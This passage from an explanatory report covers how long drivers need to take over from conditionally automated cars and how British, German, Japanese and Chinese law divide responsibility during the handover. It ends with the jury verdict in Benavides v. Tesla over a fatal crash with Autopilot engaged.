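| Older, reading | 4.0 | 0.41 | 8% | 1.2% |

The percentages in the last two rows assume that the real times were lognormal, which cannot be confirmed from a mean and a standard deviation alone. The share of very slow drivers also depends heavily on the spread, *s*. If the median stays at 3 seconds and *s* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, only about one driver in 750 needs more than ten seconds. If *s* rises to 0.8, one in 15 does. Two systems with the same typical takeover time could therefore differ fiftyfold in how often drivers need more than ten seconds, and a manufacturer that published only the average would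 hide that difference.

These figures understate how long drivers need to take over, because they measure only the time to the driver's first input. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that drivers needed at least four more seconds after that point to keep collisions acceptably rare. On the illustrative figures, about 12% of drivers would take longer than six seconds to respond, leaving them less than four of the ten seconds.

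### Fitting the time to the driver

In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time, instead of giving everyone the same amount of time, and add a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows. Across the studies they compared, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the recommended warnings left a further 6 seconds.

The same team had tried to work out the right buffer in a simulator. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) asked 57 people aged 18 to 72 to take over at 100 km/h, seven seconds (194 metres) before reaching a collision that blocked their lane. Each person did this nine times, once for every combination of three traffic levels (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. Depending on the version, they pressed a button when the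 position of a moving blue box matched its current position, the last one or the one before that.

No drivers crashed, but in heavier traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The memory task had weaker effects. It brought drivers closer to a collision and made them less satisfied with their performance, but did not clearly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

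Most drivers wanted a time budget of more than seven seconds. The researchers grouped drivers by takeover time and found that the preferred time budget was about 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time. By that formula, a driver who responds in two seconds would want 7.9 seconds, and one who needs six would want 11.3. Ten seconds would be enough for drivers who respond within about 4.5 seconds.

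Drivers did best when five or six seconds remained after their first input, and the researchers took this as roughly the right buffer. The design does not really establish that, because every request gave drivers seven seconds, so only those who responded within two had five or six left. These drivers may have done well because they were quick and alert, and a slow driver might not do as well with the same five seconds.

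The team's rule can also give slower drivers less time than faster ones. It adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time of drivers predicted to respond within three seconds, and 5.30 seconds for everyone else. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would therefore get 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 would get only 8.4. The rule matched people's stated preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But most people wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed time might also have done better. The team did not test one, and no participant drove with a time budget that adapted.

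Gomaa and colleagues suggest adapting the time budget to the situation as well. After testing 4, 8 and 12 seconds with 37 people in simulated towns and countryside, they recommended longer budgets for harmless events in complicated surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings. That seems reasonable for comfort, but less clearly so for safety, because a hazard may not be a good reason to give drivers less time if the car could have warned them earlier.

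### Age, sleepiness and disability

Age affects takeovers less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues found that it had no consistent influence on takeover time. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers in 2016, but in a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, older drivers took 4.3 seconds on average and younger ones 3.6. In the French study, Schnebelen and colleagues found that tested spatial memory, hand-eye coordination and annual mileage predicted crashes better than age did, although nobody in their sample was over 60. Their best model was right only about 71% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing that everyone would succeed, so carmakers could not use such tests to decide who is fit to take over.

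Older people may want more time than they need. Yin and Pan reported in 2020 that older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one. Laboratory tests can give drivers far less time. In *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, young and elderly drivers travelling at 25 metres a second got the request 100 metres before a stationary truck, which gave them four seconds.

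Sleepiness is a more serious problem. Feldhütter and colleagues found that tired drivers given a five-second warning braked harder, chose worse paths and ran a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. People are also groggy for some time after waking, a state known as sleep inertia. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator study in which some participants slept in a reclined seat. The car then raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to take over, three times the minimum in Regulation 157. A car at 130 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time. The car's driver monitoring should detect a sleeping driver but may miss a drowsy one.

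There is much less evidence on disabled drivers. Researchers usually recruit people who can see well and use a standard wheel and pedals, and Schnebelen and colleagues required normal or corrected vision. Some difficulties are still predictable. A deaf driver who is looking at her phone might not notice the request until the seat vibrates or the car brakes briefly. If that happens four seconds into the request, she has six of the ten seconds left. A driver who uses hand controls or has limited neck movement may understand the scene as fast as anyone but need longer to check a blind spot or grip the wheel. Manufacturers cannot estimate that extra time from an average taken from able-bodied volunteers.

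### Simulators and real roads

Nearly all of these numbers come from simulators, because it would be unethical to put a stationary car in front of a distracted driver at 110 km/h. Participants know that they cannot get hurt, so they may be more relaxed than they would be in traffic. They also know that a request is coming. In the Delft experiment, participants got nine requests, each within a minute of the automation starting, after a ten-minute practice drive. Such practice makes people faster. A real driver might get her first request after an hour of watching films, and months after she last thought about the system.

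Takeover times from real cars can be misleadingly short compared with those from simulators. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and in their review Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Manufacturers' figures usually come from trained test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so they are little help in estimating how long a customer who is reading would need.

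Real cars may also give much less warning than any simulator study would test. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports track and road trials in which two cars that could no longer keep their lane issued a takeover request about half a second before they left it. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took longer than that on average. Takeover times from ordinary owners of conditionally automated cars would be the most useful evidence, but few people have owned one, and such data appear to be scarce.

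### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is enough for most alert drivers to take control of the car and begin a sensible manoeuvre, and it is longer than most of the warnings researchers have recommended. Drivers can get used to a fixed minimum, and regulators can check it with a stopwatch. An adaptive system has to use cameras and sensors to estimate how long each driver will need, and if the estimate is too short, the driver runs out of time.

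Ten seconds to take over suits an average person in average conditions, but it doesn't allow for heavy traffic, drowsiness or a disability that slows the driver's movements. Some people will need longer even without these difficulties. If a fleet made 100,000 handovers a day, then under the illustrative distribution, the driver would have done nothing by the end of the ten seconds in about 2,200 of them.

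What happens to those drivers depends on what the car does when the ten seconds end. In most simulator studies the car reaches an obstacle, so a late driver crashes. Under Regulation 157 the car begins to stop by itself, which can be dangerous in a fast lane but is much better than hitting a stationary lorry. Ten seconds is defensible as long as the car can still control itself afterwards, but it would be a poor choice for a system that simply stopped driving.

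Giving people too much time also carries a risk. Huang and Pitts warned in 2022 that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. In their review, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as people get more time and then slowly get worse, and they want others to test this. They expect the decline to come mostly from inefficiency and annoyance, while too little time can cause a crash.

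It is therefore sensible to keep ten seconds as a minimum and let the car add to it, for example when traffic is dense or the driver looks tired. Extra time has almost no downside before a planned event such as a motorway exit. Before such an event, the car could first give early notice, so that the driver can finish a message and look around, and then request the takeover.

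## Fixing responsibility in advance for each stage of the handover

If ten seconds is too short for a driver to take over and the car crashes, a court can decide afterwards who was at fault. Several legislatures have tried to settle at least part of this in advance, so that drivers know when they become responsible and injured people know whom to claim from.

The three crashes from the motorway example show how the rules differ. The crash involving the van happens at second 4, while the system is still driving. The second happens at second 8, after the woman has taken over at second 6. In the third, the lorry hits the braking car at second 12, after she has let the ten-second transition period run out.

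### What makes a request valid in Britain

Britain has the most detailed rules, in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). The Act lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a company must take general responsibility for keeping each authorised vehicle up to standard. Section 7 covers the takeover request. It obliges the transport secretary to make rules designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

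- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the request, with particular regard to disabled users;
- the transition period is long enough for that person to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives a further signal when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with the situation if nobody has taken over.

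These rules matter in a criminal court because a driver who has not taken over loses her legal protection only after the car has made a request that complies with them. Suppose a car relies on a chime and a small symbol, and a deaf driver who is looking away notices neither. On the wording of the Act, her protection should continue however long the car waits, because the car never made a valid request.

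The Act does not set a number of seconds. The Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, described the ten seconds in Regulation 157 as a de facto international benchmark. It asked whether Britain should set its own minimum, whether different situations or users need different kinds of request, and whether all makes of car should use the same kind. The call closed in March 2026. The government had not responded by late July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

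### The driver's immunity

Section 46 makes a person the user-in-charge only while she is in the vehicle and an authorised system is engaged. Section 47 gives her immunity from any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) explain that the state has accepted that the car can drive safely without her watching, and that many driving offences require no fault, so a court could otherwise convict her for something the car did.

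She is therefore immune from prosecution over the van crash. The Act makes the company answer to a regulator rather than face prosecution in her place. The regulator can order the company to put things right, impose a financial penalty or suspend the car's authorisation.

The immunity covers only how the car is driven, including its lights and signals. The driver must still be sober and hold a licence. For every other purpose she is still legally the driver, so she is responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. She also may not use a handheld phone. If she climbs into the back, she stops being the user-in-charge and loses the immunity, but she still has the duties.

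The most important exception in section 48 is that immunity ends when the transition period ends, provided that the request was valid. In the lorry crash, the woman lost her immunity at second 10, but a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. Section 49 prevents a court from treating the car's behaviour as hers if she did not in fact bring it about. The most likely charge would concern her own failure to respond, and a driver who had suffered a stroke without warning would have a good defence to it.

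She is still protected after second 10 if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unanswered request. This helps her if the car swerves into the next lane, but probably not if it stops in its own lane exactly as the regulator approved, even though the stop put her in front of the lorry.

The other exceptions are narrower. The user-in-charge is responsible for where the car is standing after she chooses to leave it, for unpaid tolls, and for use outside the authorised conditions if she tampered with the equipment or knew that somebody else had. But she keeps her immunity if the government suspends the car's authorisation and she could not reasonably have known about it.

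A driver who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no valid transition period had run out. She can hardly do this from memory, so she will depend on the car's records. If she argues that the car failed to deal safely with her failure to respond, she needs only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

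### Inheriting a bad situation

The woman's immunity ends when she takes control at second 6, because she then stops being the user-in-charge. If she had kept reading, it would have lasted four seconds longer. The exact moment she becomes the driver depends on the car's authorisation, which must specify how the system disengages. If the car handed over as soon as it had confirmed her grip and gaze, she would become the driver at second 3.

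Section 47(3) softens this. A person who has just taken over commits no driving offence if the offence results from something the car did while she was the user-in-charge and does not also result from her own driving falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. She would be protected if the car had pulled out too close to another vehicle at second 5 and nobody could have prevented the collision at second 8, but not if a careful driver could have steered clear and she did not.

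Courts will probably decide many of these cases by how they interpret the phrase "in the circumstances". Many drivers in the French simulator experiment, for instance, steered into a car they had not noticed. A court could conclude that a careful and competent driver would have checked before changing lanes, or that somebody who had been reading until eight seconds earlier did about as well as one can expect. The weakest point in this otherwise precise scheme is that the Act does not specify how much allowance to make for a driver who has only just looked up.

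### The insurer pays first

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* (2018) deals with compensation, which is separate from criminal immunity. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who suffers injury or property damage, even if nobody has proved that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, which may include the manufacturer.

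The person behind the wheel can also claim, which is a considerable improvement for her because ordinary compulsory motor insurance covers what a driver owes to others and not her own injuries. However, the insurer does not have to pay for damage to the automated car itself, and it can refuse to pay an insured person who made software changes that the policy prohibits or did not install an update that she should have known was critical to safety. It also owes nothing to a person in charge who caused the whole accident by negligently letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate.

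A vehicle is "driving itself" under the 2018 Act when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. That appears to include a car that stops by itself after an unanswered request. In the lorry crash, the insurer would therefore still have to pay first, although the woman's criminal immunity had ended two seconds earlier. If she was hurt, a court could reduce her compensation because she had ignored the request.

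In the crash at second 8, the woman was driving, so ordinary motor insurance applies. The 2018 Act also covers accidents that an automated vehicle caused only in part, and she could argue that a late request or a bad position was part of the cause. The Department for Transport says that one policy will have to cover both the human driver and the system, so the same insurer pays the people in the other car whether or not her argument succeeds.

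The objection to this arrangement is that, after paying the victim, insurers may find it too hard or expensive to prove that a manufacturer is liable. They would then pass the cost on in premiums. Motorists would be paying for the manufacturers' mistakes, and the manufacturers would have less reason to avoid them.

### What is in force in Britain

Nobody can claim the immunity yet, because it applies only to users-in-charge of authorised vehicles. Under the 2024 Act, the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the transport minister Simon Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft and said the government would put the final text to Parliament in 2027.

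The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only vehicles on an official list. The government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) listed no vehicles as of May 2026. The first substantial part of the 2024 Act took effect that month and created permits for services resembling taxis and buses, according to Simmons & Simmons. In December 2026, a private driver in Britain can use assisted driving at most and is responsible for the whole journey.

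### Germany: take over without delay

Germany legislated earlier, in 2017, and its rules apply to cars that people have actually driven. Under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), a person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even while she is not steering. The car must be able to detect when she needs to take over and warn her with "sufficient" time in reserve, which the statute does not define in seconds.

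Section 1b allows the driver to turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, but she must remain alert enough to take over. She must do so without delay when the system asks her to, or when she recognises, or ought to recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. In German law, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation.

German law requires drivers to notice obvious circumstances, a duty that has no equivalent in the British immunity. A German driver cannot wait for a chime if other drivers are sounding their horns at her or the car keeps braking hard for no reason. This is sensible, since no system detects all its own failures. But it makes the permission to look away less certain, because a driver absorbed in a film may miss something that a judge later considers obvious.

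Under a "without delay" standard, unlike a fixed period, a driver who finishes her message before taking over may also be at fault after only 5 seconds, while a slow but conscientious driver may not be at fault after 11. This fits the evidence on how much people's response times vary, but no driver can know in advance exactly how long she has.

Injured people are less exposed to this uncertainty, because Germany makes the car's keeper strictly liable. The keeper is the person who runs the car for their own purposes and bears its costs, usually the owner. Under section 7, the keeper must pay for injury and damage that the car causes in operation, whoever or whatever was driving, unless force majeure caused the accident. The driver is also liable under section 18 unless she proves that she was not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both liabilities. When Germany legalised automated driving,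 it doubled the maximum strict liability for automated-driving accidents to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage.

In the van crash, claims would go first to the keeper's insurer, and a court would divide the loss according to how far each vehicle had caused it. The lorry driver could claim without proving that the woman or the software was at fault. The woman could defend herself by showing that she had used the system as intended, but she is worse off than she would be under the British scheme. She is still the driver under German law, and strict liability does not cover people operating the vehicle, so she would probably have to pursue the manufacturer for her own injuries.

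### Japan: ready to act immediately

Japan's parliament settled part of the question of responsibility for cars in 2019 by amending the Road Traffic Act. The amendment, in force since April 2020, treats using an automated driving system as a form of driving, so the person in the driver's seat remains the driver and keeps the general duty to drive safely.

The driver may use an automated system only within its approved conditions. While the system is driving, she may look at a screen or even hold a phone, which British law would not allow. But she must be able to notice immediately when the conditions no longer hold or the car develops a fault, and to operate the controls reliably. The usual sign is a takeover request. The Act does not set a number of seconds after the request during which she is protected, although the vehicle standards require the car to keep driving safely while the request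 is pending.

Japan's 1955 law on car injuries makes the person who operates a car for their own benefit, normally the owner, pay the victim. The owner can avoid paying only by proving that neither the owner nor the driver was careless, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. The absence of a defect is especially hard to prove for an automated car, so the owner's insurer nearly always pays. In 2018 a transport ministry expert panel recommended keeping this arrangement for automated driving and making it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers.

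The result for victims is close to Britain's. But a Japanese driver prosecuted for a crash at second 8 would have to rely on the ordinary argument that she had not been careless, whereas a British driver has immunity until a definite point.

### China: from the driver to the manufacturer

Shenzhen, in southern China, has had its own regulations on automated cars since August 2022. If a car with a driver is held responsible for a crash, the driver pays for the damage, even if the system was driving. If a defect caused the crash, the driver can then claim from the manufacturer or seller. The city also requires drivers to watch the car and its surroundings during conditional automation and to take over immediately when asked. In all three motorway crashes, the woman would have to pay for whatever share of the damage her car was held responsible for.

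This makes conditional automation in Shenzhen much like assisted driving. A driver who must watch the road gains little from a system that can drive without her, and she has to pay for its mistakes until she wins a claim against an opponent with far more resources.

The national legislature is considering a very different rule. In August 2026 it gave a first reading to a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on automated vehicles, as Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is active. It would not be responsible if it proved that the violation had nothing to do with the automated function, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Public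 comment closed on 26 September, and the draft is not yet law.

In Legal Daily's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026) (roughly, "As cars get smarter, who pays for the risk at the wheel?"), the former prosecutor Tian Zhipeng explained that a driver using assisted driving gets the fine and the penalty points even if the system ran the red light. The draft would change this only for automated driving. Few people would benefit at first, because China approved its first two models with conditional automation in December 2025, and only for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing.

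Article 97 covers violations, not compensation. An unofficial translation, *Draft Revision*, shows that the general rules on damages would continue to apply. Under those rules, the compulsory insurer pays first, up to a limit, and the parties bear the rest mainly according to fault. Manufacturers and sellers are liable for defective products. Article 99 leaves the details of compulsory insurance for automated cars to the central government.

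None of the nine articles in the chapter mentions a takeover request. Responsibility depends on whether the automated function is active. In the lorry crash, this favours the woman more than British law would, because the system was still active at second 12 and the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the stop had nothing to do with the crash. It favours her less in the crash at second 8, because the system was off. The ordinary rules for human drivers then apply, and the chapter does not protect someone who takes over when the situation is already bad.

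Shifting responsibility to the driver at deactivation also rewards bad design, because a manufacturer could reduce its own responsibility by making the system switch off as soon as the driver touched the wheel. Qi Ming, a lawyer at the carmaker Geely, told Legal Daily that late takeover requests had already led to crashes. The legislature could remove most of the problem by adding a rule like section 47(3) of the British Act, or by keeping the manufacturer responsible for a fixed time after the system disengages.

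### A protected period for drivers

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, make a similar proposal in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). They want the law to treat the computer as a driver with the same duty of care as a person. The manufacturer would pay if the computer drove in a way that would be negligent in a human.

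After a takeover request, the manufacturer would remain responsible for at least ten seconds, and nobody could blame the driver for failing to prevent a crash during that time. A court could extend this period if the situation was so complicated that a reasonable person needed longer.

Widen and Koopman's ten seconds resemble the British transition period, but the British Act protects drivers from prosecution, whereas Widen and Koopman are mainly concerned with who pays. Their ten seconds of protection also start at the request, so on a natural reading they would cover a woman who took the wheel at second 6 and crashed at second 8. She would not have to show that a careful driver would have crashed too.

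Treating the computer as a negligent driver also makes claims cheaper, because a victim could compare what the car did with what a careful person would have done instead of paying experts to find the faulty line of code. Manufacturers can object that a computer fails in ways no person does, and that the comparison would be unfair to a system that is safer overall. But courts do not excuse a human driver's bad turn just because she has driven well for twenty years.

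A stronger objection to the protected period itself is that the manufacturer would have to pay even if a driver grabbed the wheel at second 2 and swerved across three lanes without looking. Any workable version needs an exception for reckless behaviour, and lawyers would then argue about what counts as reckless in somebody who has just heard an alarm. But the exception would apply to far fewer cases than a general inquiry into whether each driver had been careful enough.

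### What manufacturers have promised

Some companies have offered to take responsibility without waiting for a statute. In October 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. The promise applied only in that mode, so it did not cover a driver who had just taken over. It also carried little financial risk, because Volvo had no such car on sale to private buyers and did not have one for years afterwards.

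When Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot, several news outlets reported that the company would accept legal responsibility while the system was engaged. The company's own position was narrower. It would answer for faults in the system, provided that the driver used it under the permitted conditions and met her obligations, including the duty to take over when asked. Koopman objected in 2023 that this amounted to accepting liability for defective products, which the law already imposed on the company. Under such a promise, Mercedes-Benz might pay after the van crash if the system had malfunctioned. It could readily argue against paying after the lorry crash, and the promise did not clearly cover the crash at second 8.

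The Chinese carmaker BYD went further, but only for parking. In July 2025 it promised to cover losses from its automated parking feature in China, and told owners to take claims to its service department instead of their insurers. An owner whose car scrapes a pillar while parking itself is therefore compensated without a rise in her premium. The promise does not apply on the road, where handovers are fast and injuries are serious.

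No company can promise to take on a driver's criminal liability, and a statement at a press conference may not give an injured stranger any right to sue. A driver who wants to rely on one of these promises should look for it in her contract and check when it ends. The manufacturer can also change the terms for later buyers. Still, the promises show that a company can price the risk of driving under narrow conditions and is willing to bear it, which weakens the argument that a statutory duty to do the same would be ruinous.

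### Where to draw the line

The oldest approach keeps the driver responsible throughout. It is simple, and police and insurers already know how to apply it. It gives the driver a strong reason to stay awake and use the system only where she should, and nobody has to establish exactly when control passed. But the manufacturer chooses the switching conditions, the warning and the length of the transition period, so punishing the driver when a request comes too late will not make future requests come sooner. It is also unfair to invite a driver to look away and then blame her for what she didn't see.

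Keeping the provider responsible until the transition period ends solves much of the problem. Drivers can learn one rule, the car can signal when it applies, and the manufacturer has a reason to make the car drive well while it waits for the driver to take over. But some people will need longer than the period allows. Drivers who respond quickly also get less protection, because taking over ends the provider's responsibility early. Section 47(3) partly addresses this disadvantage to quick drivers.

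A third possibility is to keep the provider responsible until the person has stable control. This fits the evidence on takeovers best, and it removes any advantage in handing over abruptly. In the motorway example, the provider would remain responsible until second 9. However, there is no agreed test of stable control. A driver who weaves may still be recovering from the takeover, or she may be a bad driver. The provider would also be responsible for steering it could no longer influence.

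Lawmakers can set different points at which responsibility passes for different purposes. Criminal law needs a moment that a driver can recognise as it happens, so the end of a valid transition period is the best choice, with protection for anyone who takes over sooner and inherits a bad situation. Victims need someone who must pay regardless of when control passed, such as the insurer in Britain or the vehicle's keeper in Germany. The vaguer test of stable control best suits the later dispute between insurer and manufacturer, where both sides have experts and time, and nobody is waiting for money to pay for treatment.

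| Rule | Before the request | During the transition period | After it expires | After the person has taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, driving offences (no vehicle authorised yet) | User immune; company answers to the regulator | Same | Immunity ends unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response | Person answers as driver, except for an inherited situation that careful driving could not have saved |
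| UK, compensation (no vehicle listed as of May 2026) | Insurer pays, then claims from whoever is liable | Same | Apparently the same; a user who ignored the request may get less for her own injuries | Ordinary motor insurance, unless the automated driving was part of the cause |
| Germany | Keeper strictly liable; driver must take over if the need is obvious | Keeper strictly liable; driver must take over without delay | No fixed period; culpable delay puts the driver at fault | Keeper strictly liable; driver liable unless she proves she was not at fault |
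| Japan | Owner normally pays for injuries; driver must be ready to act immediately | Same; driver must respond | No protected period; failure to respond may breach the driver's duties | Owner normally pays for injuries; driver has ordinary duties |
| Shenzhen | Driver must watch and pays for the car's share | Driver must take over immediately and pays | Driver pays | Driver pays; at every stage she can claim from the manufacturer for a defect |
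| China's draft law, traffic violations | Manufacturer or importer | Same while the system is active | Same while the system is active | Driver |
| Widen and Koopman's proposal | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, for at least ten seconds | Driver, unless a reasonable person needed longer | Driver, once the protected time has run out |

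## Responsibility where the law sets no moment of transfer

Britain's 2024 Act gives criminal courts a definite point at which a driver's immunity ends. Most countries set no such point, so their courts decide responsibility after a crash from general rules about careless behaviour and defective products. A court asks what each party should have done, not only who had control at a given second, so a driver and a manufacturer can both be responsible for the same crash.

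### Negligence and shared fault

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused their loss. Every driver owes that duty to other road users. If the woman on the motorway crashed at second 8, the lawyers would argue about how careful anyone could be after two seconds at the wheel. Many American courts make some allowance for a sudden emergency by comparing a driver who faces a danger she did not create with a careful person who has the same few seconds to think. That allowance would help the woman if the request came late, but much less if she had heard the chime and finished her message first.

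A manufacturer can also be negligent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road costs $100 a car and would prevent one death for every 50,000 cars. If a death counts as a loss of $13 million, the camera prevents an expected loss of $260 a car, so a careful company would fit it. Judges rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows *P* very well for a new system, but much of the argument in these cases is about *B*, *P* and *L*.

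When a driver and a manufacturer both contributed to a crash, American juries usually divide the fault by percentage. If the woman lost $100,000 and was 40% to blame, she would get $60,000 from the manufacturer. If she was 60% to blame, she would get $40,000 in California but nothing in Florida, which since 2023 has barred most claimants who are more than half at fault. An innocent bystander's claim isn't reduced this way, but the bystander may still not recover the full loss. In some states each wrongdoer pays only its own share, so the bystander goes without the driver's share if the driver has no money. In others the bystander can collect the full amount from either the driver or the manufacturer.

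### Three kinds of defect

In a product-liability claim, the court looks mainly at the product rather than the company's conduct. American courts recognise three kinds of defect, and a handover can have any of them.

| Defect | Example in a handover | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Every car of the model requests a takeover 3 seconds before roadworks that its sensors detected 15 seconds away, or signals the request only with a small symbol | The car was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk |
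| Warning | Nobody told the driver that roadworks end automated driving, or what the car does if she fails to respond | The warning was inadequate, and its inadequacy caused the injury |
| Manufacturing | One car gives no chime because a factory worker left its speaker unplugged | This car differed from the intended design, and the difference caused the injury |

Beth Bloom, a federal judge in Miami, set out Florida's version of these rules in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A manufacturer must build a car that is not unreasonably dangerous, but does not have to build the safest one possible. A late request for the driver to take over is therefore not always a defect. If a load falls from a lorry just ahead, the driver would have to argue instead that the car should have braked by itself.

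In Florida, an adequate warning has to mention the danger. "Keep your hands on the wheel" is only an instruction, because it does not tell the driver that she could be killed if she lets go. A manufacturer does not have to warn people of obvious dangers, and a driver who never opened the manual usually loses a claim about its contents. She may still win if the manufacturer made the warning too hard to find.

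Manufacturing defects are harder to claim for software, because every car of a model normally runs the same code, so a mistake in it is a design defect. In the Miami case, the injured people's lawyers suggested that errors in developing AI might count as manufacturing defects, since experts had not settled how to classify them. Bloom dismissed the claim because they had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design. Treating such errors as manufacturing defects would have helped claimants a lot, because they can generally prove a manufacturing defect without showing that a better design was possible.

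### The crash behind *Benavides v. Tesla*

That case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is the most important American verdict so far on a crash involving driving automation. It concerned assisted driving (Level 2), so the driver had no transition period. It is still useful for judging handovers because the jury had to divide responsibility between a driver who had stopped watching and a company whose system had made it easier to stop.

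On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62 mph (100 km/h), and the car kept steering itself. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The road ended at a T-junction, where the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

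The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, about 46 metres from the Tahoe. It showed a visual alert but gave no cause. A driver with his head near the floor would not have seen the alert, and the average takeover time in experiments is a second longer than the 1.65 seconds available. But McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed.

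In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On the final trip he had already been locked out once, and one more warning chime would have triggered another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but did little to restrict his use and gave him no training.

### What each side argued

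In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed the crash entirely on a reckless driver. McGee was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and the company said no car in 2019 would have stopped for him. It argued that Autopilot met or exceeded industry standards, that it had warned drivers in the manual and on the screen to stay attentive, and that McGee had neither read nor followed the warnings. It also argued that if manufacturers have to pay whenever someone misuses a safety feature, they will stop offering such features.

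The injured people's lawyers accepted that McGee had been careless but argued that Tesla should have expected it. They said the design had three faults: Autopilot worked on roads Tesla had not intended it for, it monitored drivers mainly through their hands on the wheel, and its emergency braking did not deal with a vehicle parked outside the lane. Cadillac's rival system already worked only on suitable roads. One of the lawyers' experts, Alan Moore, proposed suspending the steering function for a week after three forced disengagements and telling the driver each time why it had switched off. The lawyers also claimed that the warnings were inadequate.

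Causation was the hardest question. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other main expert, conceded that it would be speculation to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Bloom let the claim go to a jury because Florida law requires only that a defect be a substantial cause of an injury, not the sole or main one. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes, though he knew he was responsible for the car.

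The complaint about where Autopilot could be used is more convincing than the one about braking. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had to steer, and a man steering by hand cannot search the floor for long. It is much less clear that a 2019 car could have braked reliably for a vehicle off the road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, pointed out that a car designed to do so would also brake unnecessarily more often, with traffic behind it.

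*Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, a commentary from Marquette University Law School, noted before the trial that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. That weakened Tesla's usual defence, that the injured driver should have been watching, because Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to supervise the car.

### Two-thirds of the fault, a fraction of the money

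In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reported. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was $19.5 million and $23.1 million, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. The $329 million figure in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* includes McGee's share of the compensation.

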